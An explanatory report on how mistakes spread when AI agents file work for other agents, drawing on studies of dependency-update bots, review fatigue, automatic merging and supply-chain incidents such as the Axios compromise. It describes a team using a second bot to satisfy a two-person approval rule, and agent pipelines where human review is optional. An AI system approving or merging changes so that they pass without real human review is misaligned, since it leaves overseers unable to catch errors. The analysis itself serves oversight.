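# Reviewer trust and error propagation when AI agents file work for other agents

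## What happens when one agent files work for another?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to search and edit files, run programs and send messages to other systems. Software teams first gave agents single jobs, such as fixing one bug. Some teams now run agents in sequence, so that one studies a project and writes down what needs doing, another writes the code, and a third reviews it. Each later agent works from text that an earlier one wrote. If that text contains a mistake, the later agents may follow it faithfully, and the people responsible for the project may not look until the work is finished, if at all.

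Most of the evidence on how such mistakes spread comes from software development, where each step leaves a written record, often a public one. Agents now do much of this work. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of the changes that developers proposed in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

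Agents also write many of the requests for work. Linear's *AI usage patterns in software teams* (2026) gives weekly counts from the company's task tracker, which tens of thousands of teams use. In the week of 3 August 2026, AI created 2.44 million requests, compared with 2.48 million from people and conventional software connections. In the corresponding week of 2024, the AI count was zero to the nearest thousand. The counts cover only Linear's paying customers and do not separate requests that an agent filed unprompted from those that a person asked an assistant to write up.

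### From request to release

A software team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that also records every change. Work usually starts with an issue, a written request in the project's task tracker, such as "the export button fails on large files". Whoever takes up the issue edits a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the team's main codebase. The pull request shows each line the change would add or remove, and usually includes a short description of its purpose.

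Opening a pull request starts the automated checks, which developers often call continuous integration or CI. Most of these are tests, small programs that run the new code on a chosen input and compare the result with the one the test's writer expected. A test therefore cannot catch a mistake in the writer's expectation.

A reviewer then reads the change and either asks for revisions or approves it. Merging adds the change to the codebase, and a release delivers the new version to users. Some teams release on a schedule. Others release automatically after every merge, so for them review is the last chance for a person to stop a change before it affects anyone.

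*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by agents, gives an example of how an agent fits into this sequence. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, receives an issue, writes the code and opens a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer comments, and Copilot revises the code and replies. The agent has taken over the writing, but a person still judges the result.

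Agents have since taken on most of the other steps. When GitHub announced its Agentic Workflows system in early 2026, it listed jobs such as labelling and routing new issues, investigating failed checks and adding tests. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes an agent that reads a pull request, follows the project's written guidance and posts comments on serious problems. In a post on training its reviewer, OpenAI reported that an agent automatically reviews every pull request inside the company.

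Companies differ most over whether a person has to approve the result. GitHub promised in its announcement that Agentic Workflows would never merge a pull request automatically and that a human must always approve. An OpenAI team adopted a looser rule for a product written by Codex, the company's coding agent: "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to." Codex revises each change to that product until the agents reviewing it are satisfied.

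### Bots and agents

Automation in this process is much older than language models. A bot is a program that acts by fixed rules. For example, when a library that a project uses has a new version, a bot can open a pull request that changes the version number, using the same template text each time. Li and colleagues describe such tools as reacting to well-defined triggers within a narrow scope. Someone who knows the bot's rule can predict what its next pull request will try to do, though the new library version may still behave unexpectedly.

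An agent gets its instruction in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. GitHub's announcement gives "Improve the software" as an example of the more general instructions its workflows can take. A fixed rule could not act on that instruction, so the agent has to decide what would count as an improvement. Its decision may differ from what the person had in mind, even when its code has no bugs. A reviewer of an agent's pull request therefore also has to check whether the agent understood the job.

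### Systems in which agents create tasks

In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, one agent can pass work to another through an ordinary issue. According to GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent* documentation page, a workflow's output can become an issue that triggers Copilot to write the change and open a pull request. Each workflow run can start only one such session by default, but the limit can be raised to ten.

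GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) reports on two workflows of this sort that the company uses itself. In Plan Command, a developer types a command on an issue and an agent breaks the issue into smaller ones for coding agents to work on. GitHub attributes 761 pull requests to it, 514 of which were merged. Discussion Task Miner scans the project's discussion threads for tasks and files issues for them without needing a command. Those issues had led to 105 pull requests, 60 of which were merged. GitHub traced individual cases in which one agent turned people's discussion into an issue and another agent turned that issue into a pull request.

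OpenAI's Symphony hands more of the task list over to agents. *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes how it connects coding agents to a team's Linear board so that every open task gets an agent. For a large job, an engineer first asks an agent to study the code and write a plan. Once the engineers are happy with the plan, the agent splits it into a tree of tasks and marks which ones must wait for others. Other agents then start on the tasks that are ready. Agents also file new issues when they notice something outside their current task, such as slow code, and other agents take up many of these.

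InfoQ (2026) reported that a human developer is responsible for reviewing agent-generated issues before Symphony assigns them. But the specification OpenAI published for others to build from leaves each team to choose and document its own approval policy, so a team that copies the design could omit this review.

Kotliarskyi and colleagues built Symphony because human attention was in short supply. Their engineers could comfortably manage three to five agent sessions at once, but with more they lost track of which session was doing what. With Symphony, some teams at OpenAI merged six times as many pull requests within three weeks. But the engineers could no longer correct an agent midway, and agents sometimes produced work that missed the goal completely. Kotliarskyi and colleagues think these failures do little harm, since a team can throw the result away and improve its instructions and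 tests. That is reasonable when someone notices the failure, but nobody throws away a result that misses the goal and looks right.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, separated planning from execution more sharply in an experiment that Fortune (2026) covered in January. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* explains that "planner" agents explored the codebase and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. "Worker" agents each picked up a task, finished it and added their changes to the shared code without considering the project as a whole. At the end of each cycle, a "judge" agent decided whether to continue. Hundreds of agents ran at once, and in about a week they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser.

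Cursor's system at first included an integrator responsible for quality control and for resolving conflicts between changes. The company dropped it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. But in Lin's account, the workers have no part in judging whether a task is a good idea, so if a planner writes a mistaken task, a worker that performs exactly as Cursor intended will complete it.

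### An invented example: the inactive accounts

Suppose a manager at an online service asks for inactive accounts to be removed. A planning agent turns the request into the issue "delete accounts with no login for 12 months".

A coding agent takes up the issue and writes a program that looks up each account's last login date and deletes the account if that date is more than 12 months ago or if there is no login at all. It also writes tests based on the issue. One checks that the program deletes a test account whose last login was 13 months ago, and another checks that it keeps one whose last login was five months ago. Both pass. A review agent compares the code with the issue, finds that they agree, and approves the pull request. The company merges the change and the program runs.

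Some of the company's customers never log in. They use the service only through their own software, which connects with a key, perhaps every few minutes. The service does not record these connections as logins. The program deletes these accounts even though they are active and some may be among the busiest the company has.

The planning agent introduced the mistake when it replaced "inactive" with "no login for 12 months" in the issue. The two would mean nearly the same thing for a service that people use only through its website, which is why the issue looks so reasonable. Every later check compared the work with the issue, so the checks could catch code that departed from the issue but could not reveal that the issue itself was wrong. If the coding agent had typed 2 months instead of 12, for example, the test with a login five months ago would have failed, and the review agent would probably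 have seen the mismatch too.

To catch the mistake, someone would have had to compare the issue with the manager's request and know that some customers use only automated access. An engineer who looks after that part of the service might have spotted it in seconds. The best time to check was before any code was written, when there was only one line to read. Afterwards, a revert (a later change that undoes a merged one) would have restored the earlier code, but the company would still have needed backups to recover the accounts.

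### Survival and scrutiny

The example raises two easily confused questions: how likely an error is to survive each step, and how closely anyone looks at the work.

Survival can be written as a product. Number the checks that a piece of work passes through from 1 to *n*, and let *c*ᵢ be the probability that check *i* catches a given error, provided that all the earlier checks have missed it. The probability that the error gets through everything is

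(1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × … × (1 − *c*ₙ).

If each of three checks catches half of the errors that reach it, one error in eight survives. This calculation works only if *c*, the share of errors a check catches, is measured on the errors that earlier checks missed. A test suite and a review agent might each have an excellent record on ordinary bugs, but multiplying their miss rates on those bugs would wrongly suggest that almost nothing gets past both. For the inactive accounts, *c* is close to zero at both steps for the same reason, and another agent that compared the code with the issue again would multiply the survival probability by something close to 1.

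Whether the error survives then depends on a human reviewer's scrutiny, meaning the effort they put into examining a change. Take an engineer who would notice the problem in four out of five careful readings, and assume for simplicity that a quick glance catches nothing. If the engineer reads every change carefully, the error survives 20% of the time. If they read only one change in four carefully, the chance of catching it falls to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the error survives 80% of the time, even though the engineer is as skilled as before and the agents are no worse. The project's records may not show the difference, since a careful approval and a careless one can both be a click on the same button.

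Careful reading may have become harder to keep up. Anthropic says its merges per day grew more than tenfold. Among Linear's customers, teams that connected a coding agent went from 21 pull requests a week in June 2024 to 65 in June 2026, while teams without one went from 8 to 10. The teams with agents were already more productive, so the growth within each group means more than the gap between them. Individual changes may also take more reading. Rojas reports that 87% of the pull requests that agents started on GitHub touched more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

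None of this shows that people do look less closely, or that more errors get through if they do. A team might hire more reviewers, or save its careful reading for changes that could do serious harm. Agents might improve enough that fewer errors reach the reviewer, and a lighter look could then be a sensible use of time. To tell these possibilities apart, a study would need to measure both the reviewers' effort and the faults that remain after they approve. Effort is harder to measure because nobody can observe attention directly, so researchers rely on traces of it, such as the number of comments a reviewer leaves.

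## What did dependency-update bots show about trust in automated changes?

Before agents could write code, most of the pull requests that developers received from machines came from bots that update dependencies. A dependency is software that another project uses, directly or through other dependencies, such as a library that formats dates for an online shop. New versions fix bugs and security holes, but they can also behave differently and break the projects that use them. Developers therefore often put updates off, and some projects have nobody with the time to look for them.

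### How an update bot works

A project lists its dependencies in a file, with a version number for each. Under a common convention, a change from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5 should only fix bugs, and a change to 2.4.0 should add features without breaking existing code. A change to 3.0.0 means that code written for the old version may stop working.

A dependency-update bot watches the public registries where developers publish libraries. When a new version appears, the bot updates the version number in a separate copy of the project's code and opens a pull request, often with the library's release notes attached. The project's automated checks then run on the new version, and a developer merges or closes the pull request.

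The reviewer of a dependency update has very little to read, often a single line changing the version from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5. The pull request does not show the code that changed inside the library, so even a careful reviewer has to rely on the tests and the library's developers, or study the library.

Greenkeeper, one of the early bots, served JavaScript projects until 2020. Dependabot, which GitHub bought in 2019, became the most visible. It opened more than 75 million pull requests in 2022, according to GitHub's *A smarter, quieter Dependabot*. It offers routine updates to projects that opt in, and security updates that replace versions with known vulnerabilities. Its main rival, Renovate, gives developers more control over which updates arrive and when.

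### More updates, but few merges

*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 7,470 JavaScript projects on GitHub. Of these, 2,578 received pull requests from Greenkeeper, 3,619 displayed a badge that turned red when their dependencies fell behind, and 1,273 used neither tool. Mirhosseini and Parnin used each project's history to count every time its developers raised or lowered the version of a dependency.

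Projects with Greenkeeper upgraded dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects with neither tool, and projects with badges 1.4 times as often. The projects had chosen their own tools, so part of the difference may come from maintainers who were already keener to update. Still, projects with badges updated less than those with Greenkeeper, even though they were almost as popular and had also taken an interest in updates.

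Developers merged only about a third of Greenkeeper's pull requests. Automated checks made little difference. Developers merged 32% of the pull requests on which a checking service had run and 27% of the others. About 24% of the checks failed, so even if every merged update had passed, developers left more than half of the passing updates unmerged.

### Suspicion and fatigue

Mirhosseini and Parnin also surveyed 62 developers, seven of whom they had recruited as Greenkeeper users, and the answers suggested two reasons for the low share. One is update suspicion, in which developers distrust even harmless updates after an earlier one breaks their code. One developer, who asked "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?", had updated a library to get some bugs fixed and got new bugs along with the fixes.

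The project histories give some support to suspicion of automated updates. In the Greenkeeper group, developers downgraded a dependency about once for every six upgrades, usually two or three days after the update. Mirhosseini and Parnin took a downgrade as a sign that the new version had failed. This sign is imperfect because they also counted cases where a project narrowed the range of versions it would accept, which a cautious developer might do before anything broke.

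The other reason is notification fatigue, in which people receive so many notices that they stop paying attention to them. Greenkeeper opened a pull request for every dependency update, and library authors sometimes published several versions in a row. One library's authors released a version with debugging code accidentally left in, a second to fix that, and a third to remove a stray comma. Each release could trigger a pull request in every project that used the library.

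One developer worried about the opposite reaction, saying that the tools made less experienced engineers feel they had to "keep things green", so they spent their time responding to updates instead of improving the product. Repeated notifications from a bot may lead some people to ignore its proposals and others to accept them just to clear the list.

The survey had too few answers to show how much of the low merge rate came from suspicion, how much from fatigue, and how much from pull requests that went out of date before anyone reached them.

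### Greenkeeper's false alarms

Notices are more tiring when they are wrong. In *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happened with one kind of warning from Greenkeeper. A project can accept a range of versions of a library, such as 1.0.0 up to but not including 2.0.0. If the library then releases 1.0.1, people who install the project receive the new version without anyone merging a change. Greenkeeper ran the project's checks on such releases. If the checks failed, it opened an issue to warn the developers.

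Rombaut and colleagues collected 93,196 warnings that the dependency-update bot Greenkeeper filed as issues in 9,632 projects. In a typical project, Greenkeeper filed about half of all issues after its first warning. The bot wrote 97% of the comments on its issues, mostly to report whether the checks still failed. Developers commented on only 9% of the bot's issues, compared with 75% of the projects' other issues. One in five of the developers' comments on the bot's issues called the warning a false alarm.

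Greenkeeper provided a better test because, after a failure, it usually restored the old version of the library and ran the checks again. If the new version had caused the failure, the checks should then have passed, but they did so only 32% of the time. In the other cases, something else was wrong with the project or its checks. Rombaut and colleagues read the logs of 381 such cases and found causes including breaches of the project's style rules, missing files, network failures, and expired or missing passwords. Some of the new library versions may also have been faulty, since a check that was already failing for another reason could not detect a fault in the library.

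Developers still closed 82% of these issues, a slightly higher share than of their other issues, and at about the same speed. But the issues had so few comments that it is hard to tell how many anyone investigated before closing. The projects that received the most false alarms had good reason to investigate less, and if they did, they would have been slower to notice a correct warning.

### Dependabot and the meaning of a merge rate

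In *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (2021), Alfadel, Costa and colleagues studied 13,003 closed pull requests in which the bot Dependabot had proposed security updates to 2,904 JavaScript projects. Developers had merged 65% of them, typically within a day.

Alfadel and colleagues then read the discussions on the unmerged updates to find out why they weren't merged. Developers had rarely turned them down. In 51% of cases a newer update had replaced the old one, and in 30% a developer had already made the same update by hand. Failed tests accounted for only 3%. Counting the updates made by hand as accepted raises the acceptance rate from 65% to about 76%. The replaced updates are harder to interpret, because some teams may have merged the newer version soon afterwards and others may never have looked at either.

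*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) examined Dependabot's routine updates in 1,823 active projects. Developers merged 70% of 502,752 pull requests, half of those within about four hours of opening. In a subset of 613 JavaScript projects, the average dependency was 49 days behind its latest version when the project adopted the bot and 25 days behind three months later. The gap was already shrinking before adoption, so the bot probably caused only part of the drop.

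He and colleagues included only projects that had merged at least ten of the bot's pull requests, so these merge rates describe projects that were already receptive to it. Merge rates for bots in general were much lower. Of 20.6 million pull requests opened on GitHub between January 2019 and May 2020, projects merged 73% of those from people and 37% of those from bots. The first human response took 12 hours on average for a bot's pull request and 13 minutes for a person's. People commented on 23% of the pull requests from other people and 2% of those from bots. These differences exaggerate any prejudice against bots, because most of the bots' pull requests were dependency updates, which are seldom urgent and often go out of date.

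More recent acceptance rates still vary widely between bots and between projects. *Automated Dependency Management*, which covers about a million pull requests in 500 projects, puts Dependabot's rate at 59.5%. In Galaxy, a platform for analysing scientific data, developers merged 69% of Dependabot's pull requests and 89% of those from people, according to *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026). *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) reports that developers in nf-core, a community that builds tools for scientific analysis, merged 72% of Dependabot's pull requests, 98% of Renovate's and 97% of those from people. The two bots do much the same job, so the gap between them may have more to do with how each project sets up its bot than with whether developers trust bots.

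Pull request data also leaves out many of the updates that projects make. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced 1,677 cases in which a Java project adopted a security fix from one of its dependencies, and 42% of them had no linked pull request or issue. Among the rest, updates opened by bots reached the project in 9 days, compared with 89 days for those opened by developers. Fast merges of bot updates therefore suggest that the bots help, but they are a poor guide to how quickly projects fix vulnerabilities overall.

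### Why projects turned the bot down

Dependabot could still cause fatigue despite its higher merge rates. In 336 of the projects that He and colleagues studied, developers configured Dependabot to check for updates less often. Developers who changed the limit on open pull requests after the first three months usually lowered it.

By early 2022, 206 of the 1,823 projects (11.3%) had stopped using Dependabot. Only 27 gave reasons. Nine mentioned fatigue, seven complained that the bot could not combine related updates in one pull request, and three wanted updates to merge automatically. But 141 of the 206 switched to another form of automation, 122 of them to Renovate, so most were unhappy with Dependabot but still wanted automated updates.

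GitHub has since added ways to combine updates. Its *Tame Dependabot* (2026) still warns that the default settings can flood a project with pull requests, and that "noise is how important updates get ignored".

In February 2026, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda described in *Turn Dependabot Off* publishing a security fix for a function that almost nobody used, in a library that many projects depended on indirectly. Techzine's *Go developer questions effectiveness of Dependabot* reported that thousands of automatic warnings and proposed changes went to projects that were not vulnerable. Dependabot had matched the version number correctly in each case, but a project can depend on an affected version without ever calling the faulty function. Valsorda recommends replacing the bot with two scheduled jobs, one that scans for vulnerable code the project actually uses and one that runs the project's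 tests against the latest versions of its dependencies.

### Telling good updates from bad ones

Developers can trust a bot too little and ignore a good update, which leaves an old bug or security hole in place, or trust it too much and merge a bad one, which adds a new fault. The merge rate doesn't show which mistake they are making. Suppose a bot proposes 100 updates, of which 90 are safe and ten would break something. A team that examines them and merges 70 safe ones has the same 70% merge rate as a team that merges 70 at random, but the second team can expect to merge seven faulty ones.

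To help developers choose, Dependabot can display a compatibility score. This is the percentage of automated checks that passed when other projects made the same change of version. He and colleagues found that developers were much less likely to merge updates with low scores:

| Compatibility score | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 485,501 | 70% |
| Below 80% | 1,321 | 30% |
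| 80% to below 90% | 1,605 | 67% |
| 90% to below 95% | 1,794 | 73% |
| 95% to below 100% | 2,228 | 84% |
| 100% | 10,303 | 80% |

Developers were evidently not merging at random, but the score may not have influenced them. An update that breaks other projects will often fail the project's own tests too, and that alone could explain the pattern. The score was also unknown for almost 97% of the pull requests, and one frequent Dependabot user had not realised that the scores existed.

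Alfadel and colleagues found less sign that projects distinguished between security updates in how fast they merged them. In their statistical model, a project was more likely to merge an update within four days if it had merged a large share of the bot's earlier security updates. Neither the severity of the vulnerability nor the size of the version change, the usual warning that an update might break something, made a detectable difference. Habit seems to have mattered more than the risks of the particular update. A good record is a sensible reason to trust a bot's next proposal somewhat more, but it is little help in spotting a library whose new version is faulty.

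### Automatic merging

Some projects use automatic merging, in which developers choose a class of updates in advance and software merges every update in that class as soon as the automated checks pass. A person reviews the rule once and does not review the individual changes.

Renovate's documentation encourages automatic merging. It suggests starting with updates to the lock file, which records the exact version of every library that a project installs. These updates bring in newer versions within the ranges the developers already accept. The documentation also recommends automatic merging for tools that check code style, and for a major web framework if tests cover 100% of the project's code. Tests with full coverage run every line, but they can still miss wrong results.

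An early version of Dependabot could merge its own updates. GitHub declined to offer this in the version it later built into its site, arguing that malicious releases could then spread without maintainers' supervision. Developers used outside tools instead. Using data that ended in February 2022, He and colleagues calculated that these tools had automatically merged 8.17% of the Dependabot pull requests in their dataset. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) still cites that figure. It examines the optional waiting period that GitHub introduced in 2025 to give people time to detect malicious releases.

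The true rate of unreviewed merging is probably above 8%, because people can also merge without reviewing. When He and colleagues asked developers what they wanted from an update bot, 19 of the 84 whose answers they could classify asked for automatic merging. One conceded that it might be dangerous but called it "something that basically already happens when I merge such PRs". Another described merging perhaps 60 updates a day and had no way of knowing whether attackers had published some of them.

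Many of these developers had moved their trust from the bot to their tests. "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests," one told He and colleagues. Relying on tests can be a good use of time, since running thorough tests may reveal more than having someone read a changed version number. A team can also group a bot's updates into classes and count the past failures in each. An agent with a general instruction to improve the software produces less uniform work, so a good record on its earlier changes is weaker evidence about its next one.

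Automatic merging can also satisfy a rule meant to require a second person. Developers at the University of Cambridge use GitLab, a code-hosting system that in their setup will not merge Renovate's updates until someone other than Renovate approves them. They explain in their guide that they "get around this" with a second bot, which acts as "a basic reviewer" and approves the updates, so both the author and the approver are bots.

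## How does one bad update break projects that never reviewed it?

An update bot opens a pull request that a developer can refuse. But many new versions reach a project without a pull request, because the program that installs its dependencies can pick newer versions by itself. The project's developers also never chose most of the software this program installs.

### Direct and indirect dependencies

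A package is software, such as a library, that its author publishes for others to install. A project's direct dependencies are the packages its developers list by name. Those packages depend on others, which can depend on still more, and all of these are the project's indirect dependencies. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) examined 521 Java projects, which had a median of seven direct dependencies and 16 indirect ones.

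An error can pass through a package without anyone changing that package's code. Suppose an online shop uses an invoice package, which uses a date package to work out when payment is due. A new version of the date package starts numbering the months from 0 instead of 1. The invoice package now prints due dates that are a month early, and the shop sends them to its customers. The invoice package's own code hasn't changed, so its maintainers have had nothing to review, and the shop's developers may not know that the date package exists.

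### Version ranges and lock files

Version numbers are meant to prevent this. The package's author chooses the number, and 2.3.5 or 2.4.0 means the release should work wherever 2.3.4 did. But most registries publish the release without checking that it does.

Developers rely on the promise when they list their dependencies. The invoice package's maintainers would probably accept a range of versions of the date package, such as 2.3.4 or anything newer below 3.0.0. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research by Decan and Mens, who found that most version ranges accept new releases automatically as long as the version number indicates compatibility. Ranges save a lot of work, because without them a bug fix in the date package would reach the shop only after the invoice package's maintainers had published a new version of their own package.

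When someone installs the shop's software, the installer reads all the version ranges and usually picks the newest version that fits each one. A lock file keeps those versions fixed, including those of indirect dependencies, until someone refreshes it. However, a package's lock file normally applies only when developers work on that package. When the shop installs the invoice package, the installer uses the invoice package's range but ignores that package's lock file, so the shop needs its own lock file.

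A faulty release can therefore spread through an unrelated update. The date package's author publishes 2.3.5, which the invoice package's range already accepts. When a developer at the shop refreshes the lock file to update something else, the installer fetches 2.3.5 as well. Nobody at the shop or the invoice package has approved the change. The invoice package's maintainers came closest to approving it when they wrote the range, perhaps years earlier. Automatic merging usually waits for the project's tests to pass, but here the installer picks the new version before anyone runs a test, and it never runs the invoice package's tests.

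### How often "compatible" releases break things

Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic Versioning and Impact of Breaking Changes in the Maven Repository*, found that about a third of releases in Java's main registry contained a change that could break existing code. Such changes were as common in releases that promised new features without breakage as in releases that made no such promise. Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues repeated the study with newer data and a revised method in *Breaking Bad?* (2022), but found that 83.4% of 119,879 upgrades followed semantic versioning. Breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the projects that used the libraries, because most of the changes were in code that none of those projects called.

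Both studies looked for changes to how other software calls a package, such as the removal of a function. They would have missed the fault in the date package, whose functions kept their names and inputs but return different answers. Software can detect a missing function fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell whether a different answer is a mistake. The same change can also be harmless to one project and serious for another. For example, a project that uses the date package only to find the day of the week would not be affected.

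In *I Depended on You and You Broke Me* (2023), Venturini, Cogo and colleagues looked for JavaScript packages that had actually broken. About 12% of the packages that depended on others had broken because of an update whose version number marked it as compatible. This counts only visible failures, so the true share is probably higher.

### How many faults do tests catch?

A project's tests are often its only protection against a dependency release that keeps its functions' names but changes their results. Hejderup and Gousios measured how well tests protect Java projects that displayed badges for quality checks. They recorded which dependency functions the tests ran. In 262 of the projects, they then planted simple faults in those functions, such as replacing a minus sign with a plus, and ran the tests again. They created 1,122,420 faulty updates in all.

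They also built a tool called Uppdatera, which compares the old and new code of a dependency instead of running the tests. If it finds that the project could reach any of the changed code, it marks the update as potentially unsafe.

| Average across projects | Direct dependencies | Indirect dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to dependencies that the tests ran | 55% | 26% |
| Planted faults that the tests detected | 47% | 35% |
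| Planted faults that Uppdatera detected | 74% | 64% |

Hejderup and Gousios planted the faults only in code that the tests ran, but the tests still missed more than half of them. For example, a test that checks an invoice's total may call the date package without checking the due date. In a quarter of the projects, though, the tests caught at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies.

Hejderup and Gousios also examined 22 real pull requests from Dependabot and judged four of the updates unsafe. Three of those four had passed the projects' tests. Uppdatera flagged all four, but it also flagged six safe updates that had passed the tests, and developers who already ignore their bot's warnings might not want more of them.

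### An example with numbers

Suppose 100 packages use the date package directly, and 20 applications like the shop use each of those packages, with no overlap. The date package then has 2,000 indirect users. Assume all of them depend on the faulty function, and half install from a lock file written before 2.3.5 came out. The other 1,000 applications receive the faulty version.

The chance that a project's tests find the fault is roughly the chance that they run the function times the chance that they detect a fault in code they run. For the 100 direct users this is 0.55 × 0.47, or about 26%. For the applications it is 0.26 × 0.35, or about 9%. Tests would therefore fail in about 26 of these packages and 90 of the applications. The other 910 applications would have wrong dates and no warning.

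These percentages may be too low, because Hejderup and Gousios's count of possible calls includes some that never happen. But even if every application's tests ran the faulty function, a 35% detection rate would leave 650 applications with the fault.

The failing tests in the 26 packages protect the applications that use those packages only if maintainers notice the failure and then either publish a new version with a narrower range or tell the date package's author. One good report may be enough, because the author can publish a corrected 2.3.6 that the same ranges will accept. But any developer who refreshed a lock file in the meantime will keep installing 2.3.5 until someone refreshes that file again.

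### Left-pad: a package disappears

The best-known accidental case involved a missing package instead of a faulty one. In March 2016, after a dispute over a package name, the programmer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. One was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of a text to bring it to a given length. Many projects depended on it indirectly, so developers around the world could no longer install their own software.

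According to npm's account, *kik, left-pad, and npm* (2016), another developer published an identical replacement for left-pad, version 1.0.0, within about ten minutes. The replacement did not work for Babel, a popular tool for converting JavaScript code, because Babel used a package that required exactly version 0.0.3, so npm had to restore the original. The disruption lasted about two and a half hours.

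Asking for an exact version protects a project from a bad new release, but it made this failure harder to repair. The failure was at least obvious because installations stopped with an error message, whereas someone who plants malicious code wants the installation to succeed.

### Axios: three hours in March 2026

Axios is a JavaScript package for sending web requests. Developers download it as many as 100 million times a week, according to Cisco Talos' *Axios npm supply chain incident*. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions, which stayed available for about three hours. The attacker had tricked Axios's lead maintainer and gained access to the maintainer's computer and npm account, according to the maintainer's post-mortem, quoted by Openwall (2026). The malicious versions added a dependency that gave the attacker remote access to the computers that installed it.

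A project could fetch the malicious code without anyone deciding to update Axios. This could happen if the project's version range accepted the new version and someone installed the project without a lock file during those hours. The security training company SANS noted that organisations whose lock files held Axios at an earlier version were protected.

The release also got into other packages. Koi's *Axios compromised* identified two whose maintainers had published new versions with the malicious Axios locked in as a dependency. The installer had picked it as an indirect dependency while the maintainers were preparing their releases. Anyone who then installed those packages was also at risk.

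### Waiting before updating

Registries often remove malicious releases within hours, so a project can avoid many of them by waiting a few days before it installs anything new, a delay developers call a cooldown. The idea began as a way to reduce disruption. Tanaka and colleagues trace the cooldown in Renovate, an update bot, to 2019, when it gave authors time to withdraw a release before other projects relied on it. Depfu, another update bot, introduced a delay the same year to reduce the number of pull requests, according to Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

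Security is now the main reason projects turn on Dependabot's cooldown. Tanaka and colleagues' September 2026 study of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot found that 135 (9%) turned on the cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the 92 projects whose reasons were clear, 83 mentioned security. In 43 of these, the developers were responding to a warning from a program that checks a project's settings. No project gave up the cooldown altogether.

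A project can set a separate delay for each kind of package it uses, and Tanaka and colleagues counted 251 such settings. Developers chose one general delay in 97% of them, and 64% of those delays were seven days. Fewer than 10% of the settings had different delays for large and small version changes. In July 2026, after the study's data ended, GitHub made a three-day delay the default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Projects can still change the delay or opt out.

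Dependabot's cooldown delays only its own pull requests. Without a cooldown of its own, an installer can still fetch a malicious version that falls within a project's allowed version range, as happened with Axios. npm's installer has had a cooldown since February 2026 and Python's pip since April, according to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks*. OpenAI wrote in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* that it sped up its own use of such settings after the Axios attack.

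The evidence that cooldowns work comes from past attacks. In *The case for a cooldown*, GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. The review necessarily leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against malicious code that lies dormant for longer than the delay. Tanaka and colleagues did not test whether projects with cooldowns suffer fewer attacks.

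### Objections to cooldowns

Waiting also delays fixes. Dependabot still opens security updates immediately, but many useful fixes do not count as security updates. Risky Bulletin warns that installers' cooldowns hold back even security fixes unless the user overrides the delay. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026) argued that AI models make it easier than ever to work out from a published fix how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The same reader pointed out that if urgent fixes could skip the delay, a malicious maintainer could call a release urgent. Developers can exempt specific packages, as a few projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study did for security-critical ones such as cryptographic libraries, but this only helps if someone is watching those packages closely.

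Another objection is that cooldowns rely on other people to install updates first. Paterson (2026) argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that those who wait treat everyone else as unpaid testers: "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first." *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) adds that past attacks cannot show how quickly people would discover new ones if everybody waited.

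William Woodruff, whose November 2025 essay helped popularise cooldowns, replied that people who wait to install new releases depend mainly on security companies, which scan those releases and have a financial reason to find malicious code quickly. In a Lobsters forum thread on Paterson's essay, Woodruff pointed out that scanners, not victims, had detected several recent attacks. If that is typical, cooldowns should still work when almost everyone uses them.

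Woodruff's reply is convincing for malicious code, but less so for ordinary mistakes. A scanner that looks for password theft or hidden downloads would not flag a date package that numbers its months from 0. Someone has to use the new version and notice the wrong date, or run a test that catches it. If every project waited seven days to update, many of these faults would be found seven days later.

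Paterson would prefer registries to hold every new release for a few days before distributing it, so that scanners and volunteers could examine it first. This would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and maintainers could discover an unauthorised release before anyone installed it. Woodruff agrees this would be better but thinks it would be harder to introduce, because registries would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the queue.

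## How often are agents' pull requests merged, and what does a merge show?

An agent's code usually arrives as a pull request that somebody has to merge, so researchers have often judged agents by their acceptance rate, the share of their closed pull requests that projects merged. The rate is easy to calculate from public records but much harder to interpret.

### The AIDev dataset

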